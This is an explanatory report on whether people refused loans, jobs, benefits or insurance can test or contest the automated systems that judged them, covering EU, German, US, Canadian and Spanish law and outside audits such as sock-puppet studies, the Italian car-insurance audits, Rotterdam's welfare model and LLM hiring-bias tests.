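Judging by the text of the EU's AI Act, Article 86 already applies. The European Union amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). For the high-risk systems in Annex III, the regulation postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main duties, to 2 December 2027. It does not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so that article keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* likewise finds that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates.

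Because of other parts of the text, Article 86 applies to very few systems. Article 6, which determines when a system counts as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. The amended Article 111(2) is a larger obstacle. It exempts operators, including deployers, from "this Regulation" for high-risk systems in service before the Chapter III start date, unless the design changes significantly from that date onward. On a literal reading, an employer that has used the same screening software since 2025 owes applicants no Article 86 explanation now, and will owe none after December 2027 if the software does not change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

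The exemption's wording favours the employer, though an applicant could reasonably argue that its purpose is to spare companies from redesigning and recertifying products already on sale, and that explaining a decision requires neither. She may not even know that a high-risk system is helping to decide her case, because the Act's separate duty to tell people this is in the postponed part.

Other EU rules open some systems to outside access or testing. The Digital Services Act gives researchers access, and regulatory sandboxes allow supervised trials, but neither gives rights to the person a system has judged.

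### American credit law

Two federal statutes give Americans most of their rights over credit decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rules, a lender must generally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must give specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It may not simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

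The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when a decision relies on a consumer report, meaning information about a person that a company gathers or evaluates for others to use in decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and similar matters. A lender that refuses someone based on such a report must tell her so, name the agency that supplied it, and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. An employer must give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her based on it, so that she can object.

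After a dispute, the agency must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days. It must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or incomplete, or cannot verify.

A successful dispute works like a single, slow query. The agency deletes the missed payment, and the borrower applies again to see whether the result changes. But she can test only a correction she has already won, so she learns whether the dispute was worth the trouble only after going through it. The new application also adds an enquiry to her file. On the example scorecard, that would take 10 points off her score and leave her with 510, which is still enough for approval, but an applicant closer to the cut-off might be rejected because of the extra enquiry.

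### Scores for job applicants

Neither statute does much for an American whom an employer's own software rejects, because ECOA covers only credit and FCRA depends on a consumer report from an outside company. In January 2026 two job applicants brought a suit in California that would extend FCRA to a common kind of hiring software. They argue that Eightfold AI's scores, which help employers rank applicants, are consumer reports, and that the company and its customers must therefore give applicants the notices, copies and dispute rights in the Act.

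They have a serious argument under the statutory definition, which includes information bearing on someone's character or personal characteristics that a company supplies for use in employment decisions. A prediction of how well an applicant suits a job could fit that description. A software vendor can answer that it only helps employers sort the applications they receive and is not in the business of reporting on people. Eightfold has denied collecting applicants' data from social media and says it works with information from candidates and its customers.

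If such scores are consumer reports, an applicant could see the vendor's report on her before the employer turned her down. She could correct a wrong job title or a missing degree. Disputing the score itself would be much harder, because the vendor can check a degree against a university's records but has no record to check a prediction against. A query would help most in that kind of dispute, but FCRA would not require the vendor to rerun her application with one line changed.

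State rules add some rights outside credit. In 2025, California's privacy regulator completed rules for businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and lending. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must notify people before using the technology and, on request, explain its logic and the outcome, though they may withhold trade secrets. In many cases they must also let people opt out or appeal to a human.

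Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as passed, would have required organisations to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal. Legislators postponed it in 2025 to leave time for revision, so the 2024 text does not reliably show what rights people have now.

| Law | Notice | Data | Explanation | Correction | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes, for solely automated decisions | Yes | No |
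| Section 37a and the new lending rules, Germany | For loan refusals | Yes | Yes, including the main weights | Through the GDPR | No |
| AI Act, Article 86, EU | No | No | Yes, but few systems covered yet | No | No |
| FCRA, US | Yes | Yes | Main factors in a credit score | Yes | No |
| ECOA, US | Yes | No | Specific reasons | No | No |
| California's rules, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through the state's privacy statute | No |
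| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | Yes | Types and sources only | Principal reasons | Yes | No |

None of these laws prevents an organisation from offering a test of its own accord.

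## What happened where people were given a simulator or a public formula?

The German credit agency SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, which some 11,000 banks, shops, phone companies and other firms can consult, according to Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*. In 2022, years before section 37a took effect, it put a simulator online where people could test how changes would affect their score. In March 2026 it introduced a new score with a public formula. People can now calculate that score exactly, but some still cannot find out why their rating fell, get an error corrected or tell which score a lender will use.

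### A rough simulator

The simulator asked seven questions, one for each of the factors SCHUFA considered most important, and then gave a rough credit rating. Users could change an answer, for example about instalment loans or moving house, and recalculate as often as they liked. This let them run counterfactual queries, but not on the model that scored them. The simulator left out ten of the 17 possible factors and did not use the user's own file, and SCHUFA kept the formula secret.

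*Schufa to Launch Simpler, Transparent Credit Score With Free Digital Access*, a Particle.news summary, says the simulator matched the real score class roughly 60 per cent of the time, but gives no source for the figure. Whether that is good depends on how people are spread across the classes. If 60 per cent of them were in one class, a simulator that always named that class would do equally well. The figure also doesn't show how well the simulator predicted score changes, which matters more to someone deciding whether to take out a loan.

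The simulator also had no single real score to match. SCHUFA had more than 50 scores, including six for different industries and others for particular transactions or customers, as heise's *NextGen Scoring* reports. People who asked for their own data saw a "basic score", which was a weighted average. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, said this average played no role in decisions. SCHUFA had modelled the simulator on it and on the score for banks. Birkholz conceded that the simulator could not be completely satisfactory.

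Commercial simulators in the United States have a similar problem. Credit Karma, a personal finance company, shows its members how a new loan or a missed payment might change their VantageScore, but many lenders use a FICO score, which a different company designs. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, compared scores sold to consumers with scores sold to lenders and found that about one consumer in five would probably receive a meaningfully different score from the one a lender would see. The comparison covered only the scores themselves, and a simulator's forecast of a change can add further error.

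### Twelve numbers to add up

SCHUFA launched its new score on 17 March 2026. It runs from 100 to 999 and has twelve criteria, each worth a fixed range of points. SCHUFA promised people would be able to calculate it from their own data without statistical expertise. Jäger lists the criteria as SCHUFA published them that month.

| Criterion | Points | How the points are awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | 264 if none; no score at all if one is unsettled |
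| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | More for an older contract |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | More for an older card |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Fewest up to seven months, most from 20 years |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | 36 if none or over two years old |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past year | 0–117 | 0 for three or more |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past year | 0–99 | 99 for none or one, 0 for four or more |
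| Instalment loans taken out, past year | 0–66 | 66 for none, 0 for three or more |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | 61 if no loan or up to three years, 0 for over six |
| Instalment loan record | 0–19 | 19 if repaid, 9 if no loan, 0 if open or badly ended |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | 55 for a current mortgage or a guarantee |
| Identity check | 0–38 | 38 if a bank or similar firm has checked |

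The minimums add up to 100 and the maximums to 999, so the formula has no hidden starting total and no extra points for combinations. A person who knows what is in her file can work out on paper, without a test interface, how this score would change if anything in the file were different.

A borrower whose file wrongly shows a settled default gets 100 points for that criterion at first, 135 after a year and 152 after two. Without the entry, she would get 264. The mistake lowers her score by 164 points in the first year, 129 in the second and 112 in the third. If the file shows the default as unsettled, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells the enquiring company about the default.

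The table also shows that someone who moves after 20 years at the same address can lose 94 points, nearly as many as for a default settled two years earlier. A single event can affect several criteria. For example, a person with no instalment loans who takes out a seven-year car loan loses 61 points for the remaining term and nine for the loan record, plus any deduction for having borrowed recently.

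SCHUFA could publish such a simple table because it had built a simpler model. Under the old system, applying for a credit card with a new bank could affect the score in six ways, heise reports, and the developers wanted to reduce that to two or three. They also removed criteria that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards. According to SCHUFA, which had not yet finished validating the model, newer data had made it better at distinguishing good risks from bad, but the simplification offset that gain and left it about as accurate as before.

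### Downgrades without an explanation

The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) analysed early complaints about the new score that people had brought to its members' advice centres between March and May 2026 (*Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, 2026). Some people had fallen from the top rating to "good", "acceptable" or lower although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One man reported that the old system had upgraded him a day before the new one sharply downgraded him.

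The federation notes that these were especially striking cases, analysed qualitatively, and that they cannot show how common such problems are. People whose ratings rose also had little reason to visit an advice centre. But the cases show what a public formula can leave unexplained.

A person can use the table to see how her new score is calculated, but not why she did better under the old system, because that formula remains secret. To find out, she would need to run the same file through both models, much as Citron and Pasquale proposed. SCHUFA did tell people that the old and new scores were not directly comparable. That warning is fair, but it doesn't identify which criterion lowered a person's rating.

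The table does explain other complaints. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts felt harmed by a score of 695. None of the twelve criteria measures savings, and SCHUFA does not store information about income or wealth, so his savings could not have raised his score directly. He might reasonably object to such a model, but it had not processed his file incorrectly.

Several people thought the criteria penalised sensible behaviour, such as changing banks to avoid fees or moving for a job. Some felt forced to consider their score before switching provider or signing a contract. SCHUFA replies that it counts several bank enquiries within 28 days only once, so comparing accounts should not lower a person's score. But someone who changes accounts several times a year can still lose points.

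A 22-year-old complained that the model treated ordinary features of his age as risks. According to SCHUFA, age is not a criterion, and two thirds of people between 18 and 25 have a "good" or "excellent" score. But a 22-year-old cannot have been an adult bank customer for 20 years, and few will have lived at one address for that long. Judging whether the model disadvantages young people would also require knowing what share of older people have those ratings. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren*, the consumer advice centre considers the complaint only partly justified.

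### Knowing the points and contesting them

One person in the federation's sample disputed SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address. He could look up how many points the mistake took off his score, possibly as many as 94. But SCHUFA would correct it only if he paid for and supplied an official certificate of residence, and it did not tell him where the wrong information had come from. Another man wrote in early April to request information and a correction, and had no answer by early May. A third asked for a review and was told only that his score was correct and could not be changed.

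These people needed somebody at SCHUFA to examine the evidence and answer them, not more queries. The federation vzbv had already demanded in an earlier paper, *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, that credit agencies employ enough people to handle such requests.

Consumers can also take a dispute to SCHUFA's ombudsman for free. The ombudsman's decisions bind the agency in disputes worth up to €2,500, according to *Credit rating*, a consumer guide. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside judgments in four cases brought by consumers about how fully SCHUFA must explain its scoring, and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing.

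A public formula can at least make a legal objection more precise. Section 37a now forbids scores based on address data, and SCHUFA's March table gave up to 94 points for time at an address. A lawyer could argue that the ban covers where someone lives but not how long she has lived there. Only a court can settle that question, but the table shows a consumer that the answer could affect her score.

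### Scores that the public formula does not cover

SCHUFA advertises the new score as one that individuals and companies both see, so that customers can talk to bank advisers on an equal footing, but in 2026 many companies did not yet use it. Jäger reports that about a quarter of SCHUFA's business partners would use the score at first and half were expected to by the end of the year, while banks were not due to apply it until 2028. According to Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, it will fully replace the old industry scores by the end of 2028. Until then, someone can calculate her new score correctly and still be refused a loan because of an old one.

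Some other scores will remain after the changeover. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA had been selling banks a separate mortgage score since summer 2025. Banks were requesting it about 300 times a week, according to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026). Some large customers can also buy further information from a pool of 40 criteria, such as how many loans a person has or the size of their loan and leasing commitments.

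SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score, and that the new one was meant to replace only the six industry scores. But heise reported the project's slogan as "One score for all", with an exception for highly individual models. That exception fits a model built for one bank better than a mortgage score sold to banks in general.

Banks have good reasons to use more than one model. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary in the financial trade press, notes that a bank should not assess a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 consumer loan. It criticizes SCHUFA for promising transparency when consumers cannot see the additional scores in the same way. Section 37a may help, because a mortgage applicant could use it to ask for the main weights of the mortgage score. The consumer federation had asked in June whether the new rules would reliably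 cover every external credit score.

Even full disclosure by SCHUFA would not reveal a lender's own model. SCHUFA says that more and more companies use their own scoring systems and combine its information with other data and with what customers tell them. BaFin, the German financial regulator, found in 2019 that banks with internal rating systems often fed outside credit scores into them, particularly for retail customers. A study described by idw, a German science news service, found that agency data matter less to a bank that already knows the applicant than to an online shop that hardly knows her. A recorded default also influenced lenders more than the score did. So a borrower who knows that deleting a default would add 164 points may still underestimate or overestimate how much the deletion would help her application.

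SCHUFA's business customers can test the score across many consumers, while an individual can only calculate her own result. The agency keeps old records of loans, debts and insolvencies for millions of consumers, and companies can use them to see what the current score would have been in the past, according to banking.vision, an industry blog. A bank can then check how the score would have performed.

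### Canada publishes the formula it uses

Canada's Express Entry system, which selects many of the country's skilled immigrants, ranks candidates by a public formula rather than a private model. The formula gives each candidate up to 1,200 points for factors such as age, education, language skills and work experience. The government publishes the full points table and an online calculator, and candidates can enter invented details without applying. A candidate without a spouse or partner can see, for example, that turning 30 will reduce her points for age from 110 to 105 and that a nomination by a province would add 600.

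The calculator follows the same rules as the official ranking, but it accepts whatever the user types. An immigration officer later checks the documents, and if the official system produces a different total, the official one counts. Even with a correct total, a candidate cannot know in advance whether it will be enough. The government invites the highest-ranked candidates in each round, so the cut-off depends on how many places it offers and who else is waiting.

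Knowing the points gives a candidate no right to challenge them. When the government stopped awarding points for job offers in March 2025, those affected could use the calculator to see exactly how many points they had lost, either 50 or 200. They might have opposed the policy, but because the loss came from the policy itself, there was no mistake they could ask someone to correct.

### BOSCO and the rules it was meant to follow

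Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, and power companies use a state program called BOSCO to check who qualifies. The government published the eligibility rules but not the software that applied them. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, used the rules to build its own online tool so that people could check whether they were eligible.

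The tool gave people an independent answer to compare with the official one, rather than imitating BOSCO. Some learned that BOSCO had refused them although they appeared to qualify. Civio asked the government for BOSCO's technical documents and source code. It obtained some of the documents and concluded from them that BOSCO was wrongly rejecting certain eligible people, including some who received widows' pensions.

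Spanish law determines who should get the discount, so if BOSCO and Civio's tool give different answers, that points to a mistake in the program, in the household's data or in Civio's reading of the rules. A comparable tool could not show that SCHUFA's score was wrong, because no law determines how many points a person should get for 20 years at one address.

The government refused to release the source code, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed. Spain's Supreme Court overturned those decisions on 11 September 2025 and ruled that Civio was entitled to the code. The court gave particular weight to transparency where public authorities use software to decide on people's social rights.

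With the code, Civio could run any number of invented households through the program without asking the ministry. It would need the version that the power companies use, and would have to supply the income and pension data that BOSCO normally gets from public records. A refused household would still need to check those records, because even a correct program will reject an eligible family if its recorded income is too high.

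## What have outsiders found by testing systems without the owner's help?

Civio had to go to Spain's Supreme Court to win the right to BOSCO's code. Most outsiders who test an automated system have neither the code nor permission. They submit invented or altered cases, usually through the same website or form as everyone else, and compare the results.

### From paired letters to algorithms

Researchers tested people this way long before they tested software. According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. It relies on paired tests, which use two applications that differ only in the trait under study. For example, a Black tester and a white tester with the same stated income ask the same agent about the same flat, and the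 researchers compare what the agent offers each of them. US law gives such testers some protection. In 1982 the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue a company that had allegedly told her falsely that it had no flats free, even though she had never meant to rent one.

Two testers who apply in person always differ in more than race, and testers who expect discrimination may unintentionally provoke it. Written applications avoid both problems. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Some CVs had distinctively white names, such as Emily, and others had distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha. Those with white names received about 50 per cent more callbacks.

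Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger version in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest US companies. Employers contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than applicants with white names. The researchers sent each company enough applications to compare companies with one another, and found that the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that applicants with Black names lost.

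Sandvig and colleagues proposed adapting these methods to online platforms and described five designs.

| Design | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm | Owners keep it secret, and its behaviour also depends on data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw | Users misremember, and the answers do not show causes |
| Scraping audit | Sends automated requests and saves the answers | It often breaks the site's terms of service |
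| Sock-puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users | It deceives the platform and feeds it false data |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to act as testers | Paying them is expensive |

They thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, partly for a legal reason they found absurd. In their reading, using a program to pose as a user might break US computer-misuse law, but hiring a person to do the same thing probably would not.

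They also expected more hostility than housing researchers had met. A housing study estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, and no single landlord matters much to the result. But someone who audits a search engine or a scoring system usually accuses one identifiable company, which can afford to fight back.

### How to build a sock puppet

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create artificial users and record how a system treats them. This method suits systems that respond to a person's behaviour over time, such as a video feed, because they have no form on which a tester could change one fact.

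*Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used automated Firefox browsers as puppets, each with Kyrgyz as its preferred language. A program opened the home page, ran searches, played videos and recorded every recommendation. The researchers used each puppet only once, so that one test could not affect the next, and ran them all on computers inside the country.

Sock-puppet accounts need more disguise on TikTok. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers made each account appear to be in the United States by routing its traffic through a residential internet address there and matching its language and time zone to that address. A language model then predicted how a user with a given interest and opinion would react to each video.

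*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025) reports 323 experiments with hundreds of accounts set in Texas, New York and Georgia. The researchers first showed each account videos that favoured one party, then recorded what TikTok recommended. The accounts viewed about 394,000 videos between 30 April and 11 November 2024. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.8 per cent more recommendations matching their own party than accounts that started with Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more recommendations matching the opposing party than the Republican accounts did.

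Another team ran 120 puppet accounts on X during the same election. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that right-leaning accounts gained the most from recommendations to people who did not follow them. Neither gap by itself shows that a company favoured a party, since a feed also depends on what people post and how others respond.

Some sock-puppet accounts may not work as auditors intend. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits three years later, which took about nine person-months and produced significantly different results. Data obtained under the GDPR suggested that TikTok's recommender may have ignored the puppets' explicit actions in some tests. Following an account through the website seemed not to work even for genuine users. An audit could therefore conclude that an action has little influence on the feed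 when the system never took it into account.

Someone refused a loan or a job usually wants to know how a particular fact in her file affected the decision. The closest precedents are audits that changed such facts directly.

### Car insurance and the driver's birthplace

Italian drivers must have liability insurance, and many look for it on comparison websites, which ask for their gender and place of birth. Since a 2011 ruling by the EU's highest court, insurers may not charge men and women different premiums. In 2014 the Italian insurance regulator also asked companies to stop taking country of birth into account, though the request was not binding.

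In *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021) checked whether insurers had complied. They invented 2,160 drivers by combining seven facts, such as age, city of residence and claims history, and entered them on a popular comparison site in July 2020. The site returned 19,608 quotes from nine companies.

Prices on such a site can change from hour to hour, or because a company is experimenting on its customers. The researchers therefore sent queries in blocks of 12, varying only gender and birthplace within each block, in random order. At the end of many blocks they repeated the first query exactly to measure the noise. The average of the five cheapest quotes differed by no more than €5 in 89 per cent of these repeats, but in only 5 per cent of the comparisons between a driver born in Ghana and an otherwise identical one born in Milan.

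*Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) repeated the audit with 7,680 queries in January 2024, using different foreign countries of birth. The table shows how much more a driver was quoted than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan, measured as the median difference in the average of the five cheapest quotes.

| Birthplace | July 2020 | January 2024 |
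|---|---|---|
| Rome | €7 | €2 |
| Naples | €53 | €113 |
| Romania | €39 | Not tested |
| Ghana | €84 | Not tested |
| Laos | €78 | Not tested |
| Morocco | Not tested | €252 |
| China | Not tested | €128 |

The penalty for foreign birth clearly persisted, but the table cannot show whether it grew. The later audit left out 18-year-olds and residents of Rome and added facts such as education, so even the two figures for Naples cover different groups of drivers.

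Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy, so few insurers can have had enough Laotian customers to measure their risk. For Laotians, this weakens the defence an insurer might offer, that people who learned to drive abroad have more accidents in Italy. Four of the nine companies also appeared to use neither gender nor birthplace, so an insurer can evidently operate without using either.

The median difference between men and women was zero because differences in individual cases cancelled out. The five-quote average stayed within €5 in only 39 per cent of the pairs. Some women would have paid well over €100 less as men, and some men would have paid that much less as women. A regulator looking for a systematic disadvantage would have found none, even though a woman who could rerun her own application as a man might have found a large difference.

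She still might not have learned who was responsible. In the pairs where the cheapest quote favoured the man most, the company that gave him that quote was missing from the woman's results 84 per cent of the time. An outsider can't easily tell whether the insurer declined to quote or the website failed to show its offer. To check whether the website was causing the general pattern, Fabris and colleagues tested one insurer's own site, where gender and birthplace also affected the price.

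Real drivers can experiment less freely than researchers who use invented drivers. AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* quotes a driver who can no longer compare prices in this way because the system already holds the driver's details, linked to an Italian tax code. The code contains the holder's place of birth, so the driver cannot change that detail.

### Rotterdam's welfare recipients

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model used 315 facts about each person to produce a risk score, and the city referred people with scores in the top tenth for investigation. Officials went into some of their homes, looked through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

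The journalists who tested this model had some help from its owner, but it took nearly two years to get. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent freedom of information requests across Europe, and only Rotterdam handed over a working model. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city refused to release the model's training data, then accidentally disclosed it in the source code of a web page of charts.

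With the model file and these records, the journalists could run as many counterfactual queries as they liked. To test gender, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. People were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged when listed as women. In the same test for language, people were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged when listed as having poor Dutch rather than good Dutch.

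Their results also show how comparing groups can mislead. Parents' share of the high-risk group was about 1.7 times their share of the whole dataset. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the parents' disadvantage therefore came from other things parents tend to share, such as a past relationship. A mother who wanted to know whether she was under suspicion because of her children would need the second kind of test.

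WIRED magazine, which worked with Lighthouse, used the model's scores to tell the story of an invented single mother called Sara. The story, reprinted in Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), starts with a typical 30-year-old man on welfare and changes his characteristics step by step until his profile matches Sara's. A higher rank means greater suspicion, and anyone ranked above about 27,000 risks investigation.

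| Change, added to those above it | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16,815 |
| Woman instead of man | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The smallest change pushes Sara's score past the cut-off, but only because the other changes came first. If she removed just her money problems from her file, her score would drop below the cut-off, and she might blame them for the whole result. The size of each change's effect also depends on the order of the changes. This is because the model combines 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, and the questions may differ for a woman and a man. Being male can therefore raise one person's score and lower another's.

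The journalists found some flaws by looking at how the model received its data. The model recorded a 1 if a caseworker wrote any comment in a certain field and a 0 if the field was empty. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". A welfare recipient could have discovered this with two queries, but only if she knew the field existed.

Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of its investigations, so the experiment could not show whether the people the model flagged were more likely to break the rules. The records were also unrepresentative. About half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with about 21 per cent of recipients the city had picked at random. Only 52 people in the records were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Braun and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on artificial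 data and got mostly similar results.

### Language models that read CVs

Employers now use language models to screen applications, and researchers can test many of the same models by paying for an ordinary account. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

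OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their only evidence for the older generation is one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They also say its bias exceeded the 1.6-point gap that Kline and colleagues found within employers, but it was about the same as the human recruiters' average gap of 2.1 points in that study.

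The effects on individuals were much larger than these averages suggest, as they were with gender in Italy. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in about 6 per cent of pairs, and in nearly a third of those it chose the Black name. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in about 15 per cent of pairs, although its overall gap was only three points. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race. The researchers did not compare two white names or two Black names of the same gender, so they could not tell how often a change of name alone would alter the answer.

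The study is also weak evidence about any particular employer. A company might use a different model, give it the job's criteria, remove names first, or ask for a ranking instead of a yes or no, and a recruiter might overrule the result. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that bias depends on the model and the prompt, but they used the same short prompt throughout. They also mention a June 2026 ruling that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants, but a test of publicly available models cannot show whether Workday's software discriminated.

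Removing names from CVs may not hide a person's background, because schools, languages and hobbies can also suggest it. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examines how well models can infer ethnic background from anonymised CVs for professional jobs in Australia. It warns that the results depend on how researchers set up the test, and that a model's ability to infer someone's background does not prove that the model would use it in hiring.

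An audit of one employer's system would also go out of date. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that researchers need dozens of matched CVs for each type of job, and would have to repeat the work whenever the vendor retrained its model. The paper proposes generating the test CVs automatically, which would make frequent testing easier for a vendor, but an outsider may not know that the model has changed.

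### Do owners fix what outsiders find?

Sandvig and colleagues describe an early success. Travel agents and rival airlines noticed that SABRE, the flight reservation system owned by American Airlines, often listed an American flight first even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. After antitrust investigations, a 1984 regulation required companies that ran reservation systems to tell anyone who asked how the systems ranked flights and how much weight each criterion had.

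The best-known case involving machine learning is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The products were wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but for no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported a second test in 2019. All three companies had released new versions, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower. The second test also covered products from two companies that were not in the first audit. Amazon's was wrong for 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's for 22.5 per cent.

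This suggests that public criticism made the three companies act, but it is not conclusive. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have been improving too. The companies also knew which set of photographs the auditors had used. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the gender-guessing feature.

The Italian insurers have a worse record. In 2010 a Tunisian citizen who had lived in Italy since 1992 sued his insurer for charging him 30 per cent more because of his citizenship. Two companies settled the case by promising to remove citizenship from their models, and in 2014 the regulator made its request about birthplace. The audits of 2020 and 2024 found that birthplace still raised prices. Both audits identified the insurers only by number, so readers cannot tell whether the two companies kept their promise. Anonymity may also have spared the insurers the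 kind of pressure that Microsoft and IBM faced.

Rotterdam suspended its model in 2021, before the journalists obtained it. The city accepted their overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions, but it declined to share details of the replacement it was developing. Outsiders would have had to start again to find out whether the new model was any fairer.

### Terms of service, bans and the law

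The insurance website also interfered with the second Italian audit by blocking automated queries, even though Rondina and colleagues kept changing their internet address. They entered some queries by hand and dropped several of the values they had planned to test, so they have no figures for 18-year-olds or for people born in Romania.

Many websites' terms of service forbid automated queries and false accounts. In the United States, researchers long feared that breaking such terms was also a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. By 2014 one of Sandvig's co-authors had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Sandvig and other researchers sued the government in 2016 because some of them wanted to use invented job seekers to test hiring websites for discrimination.

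In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C. held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It dismissed the case because the planned research was therefore not criminal. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but left open whether a contract or policy alone can make access unauthorised.

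Companies can still sue for breach of contract, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) draws attention to laws against fraud. Sock puppets depend on deception, because a platform that recognised them might treat them differently from real users. Researchers usually avoid using a living person's identity, and in many studies they deceive only a recommendation algorithm. The risk is greater when real people interact with a puppet without knowing it is fake.

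A company can cut off researchers' access without suing them. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using data from volunteers to study political advertising. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow public posts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wants online-safety regulators to be able to penalise platforms that actively disrupt independent audits.

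In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a voluntary remedy. AI developers would promise not to take legal action against people for testing their models, or suspend their accounts for it, as long as the testers act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could decide who qualifies. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to send each report to every developer whose model might share the problem.

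A safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people for testing a system, would help people like Gao and colleagues, who test models that anyone can pay to use. It would help a refused borrower much less, because banks do not sell access to their scoring models. She also needs the bank to let her query the model.

### What permission would add

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that outside researchers and users typically have only black-box access, while a company's own staff can see inside the model. A test interface would also give people only black-box access, but to systems that outsiders now cannot reach at all.

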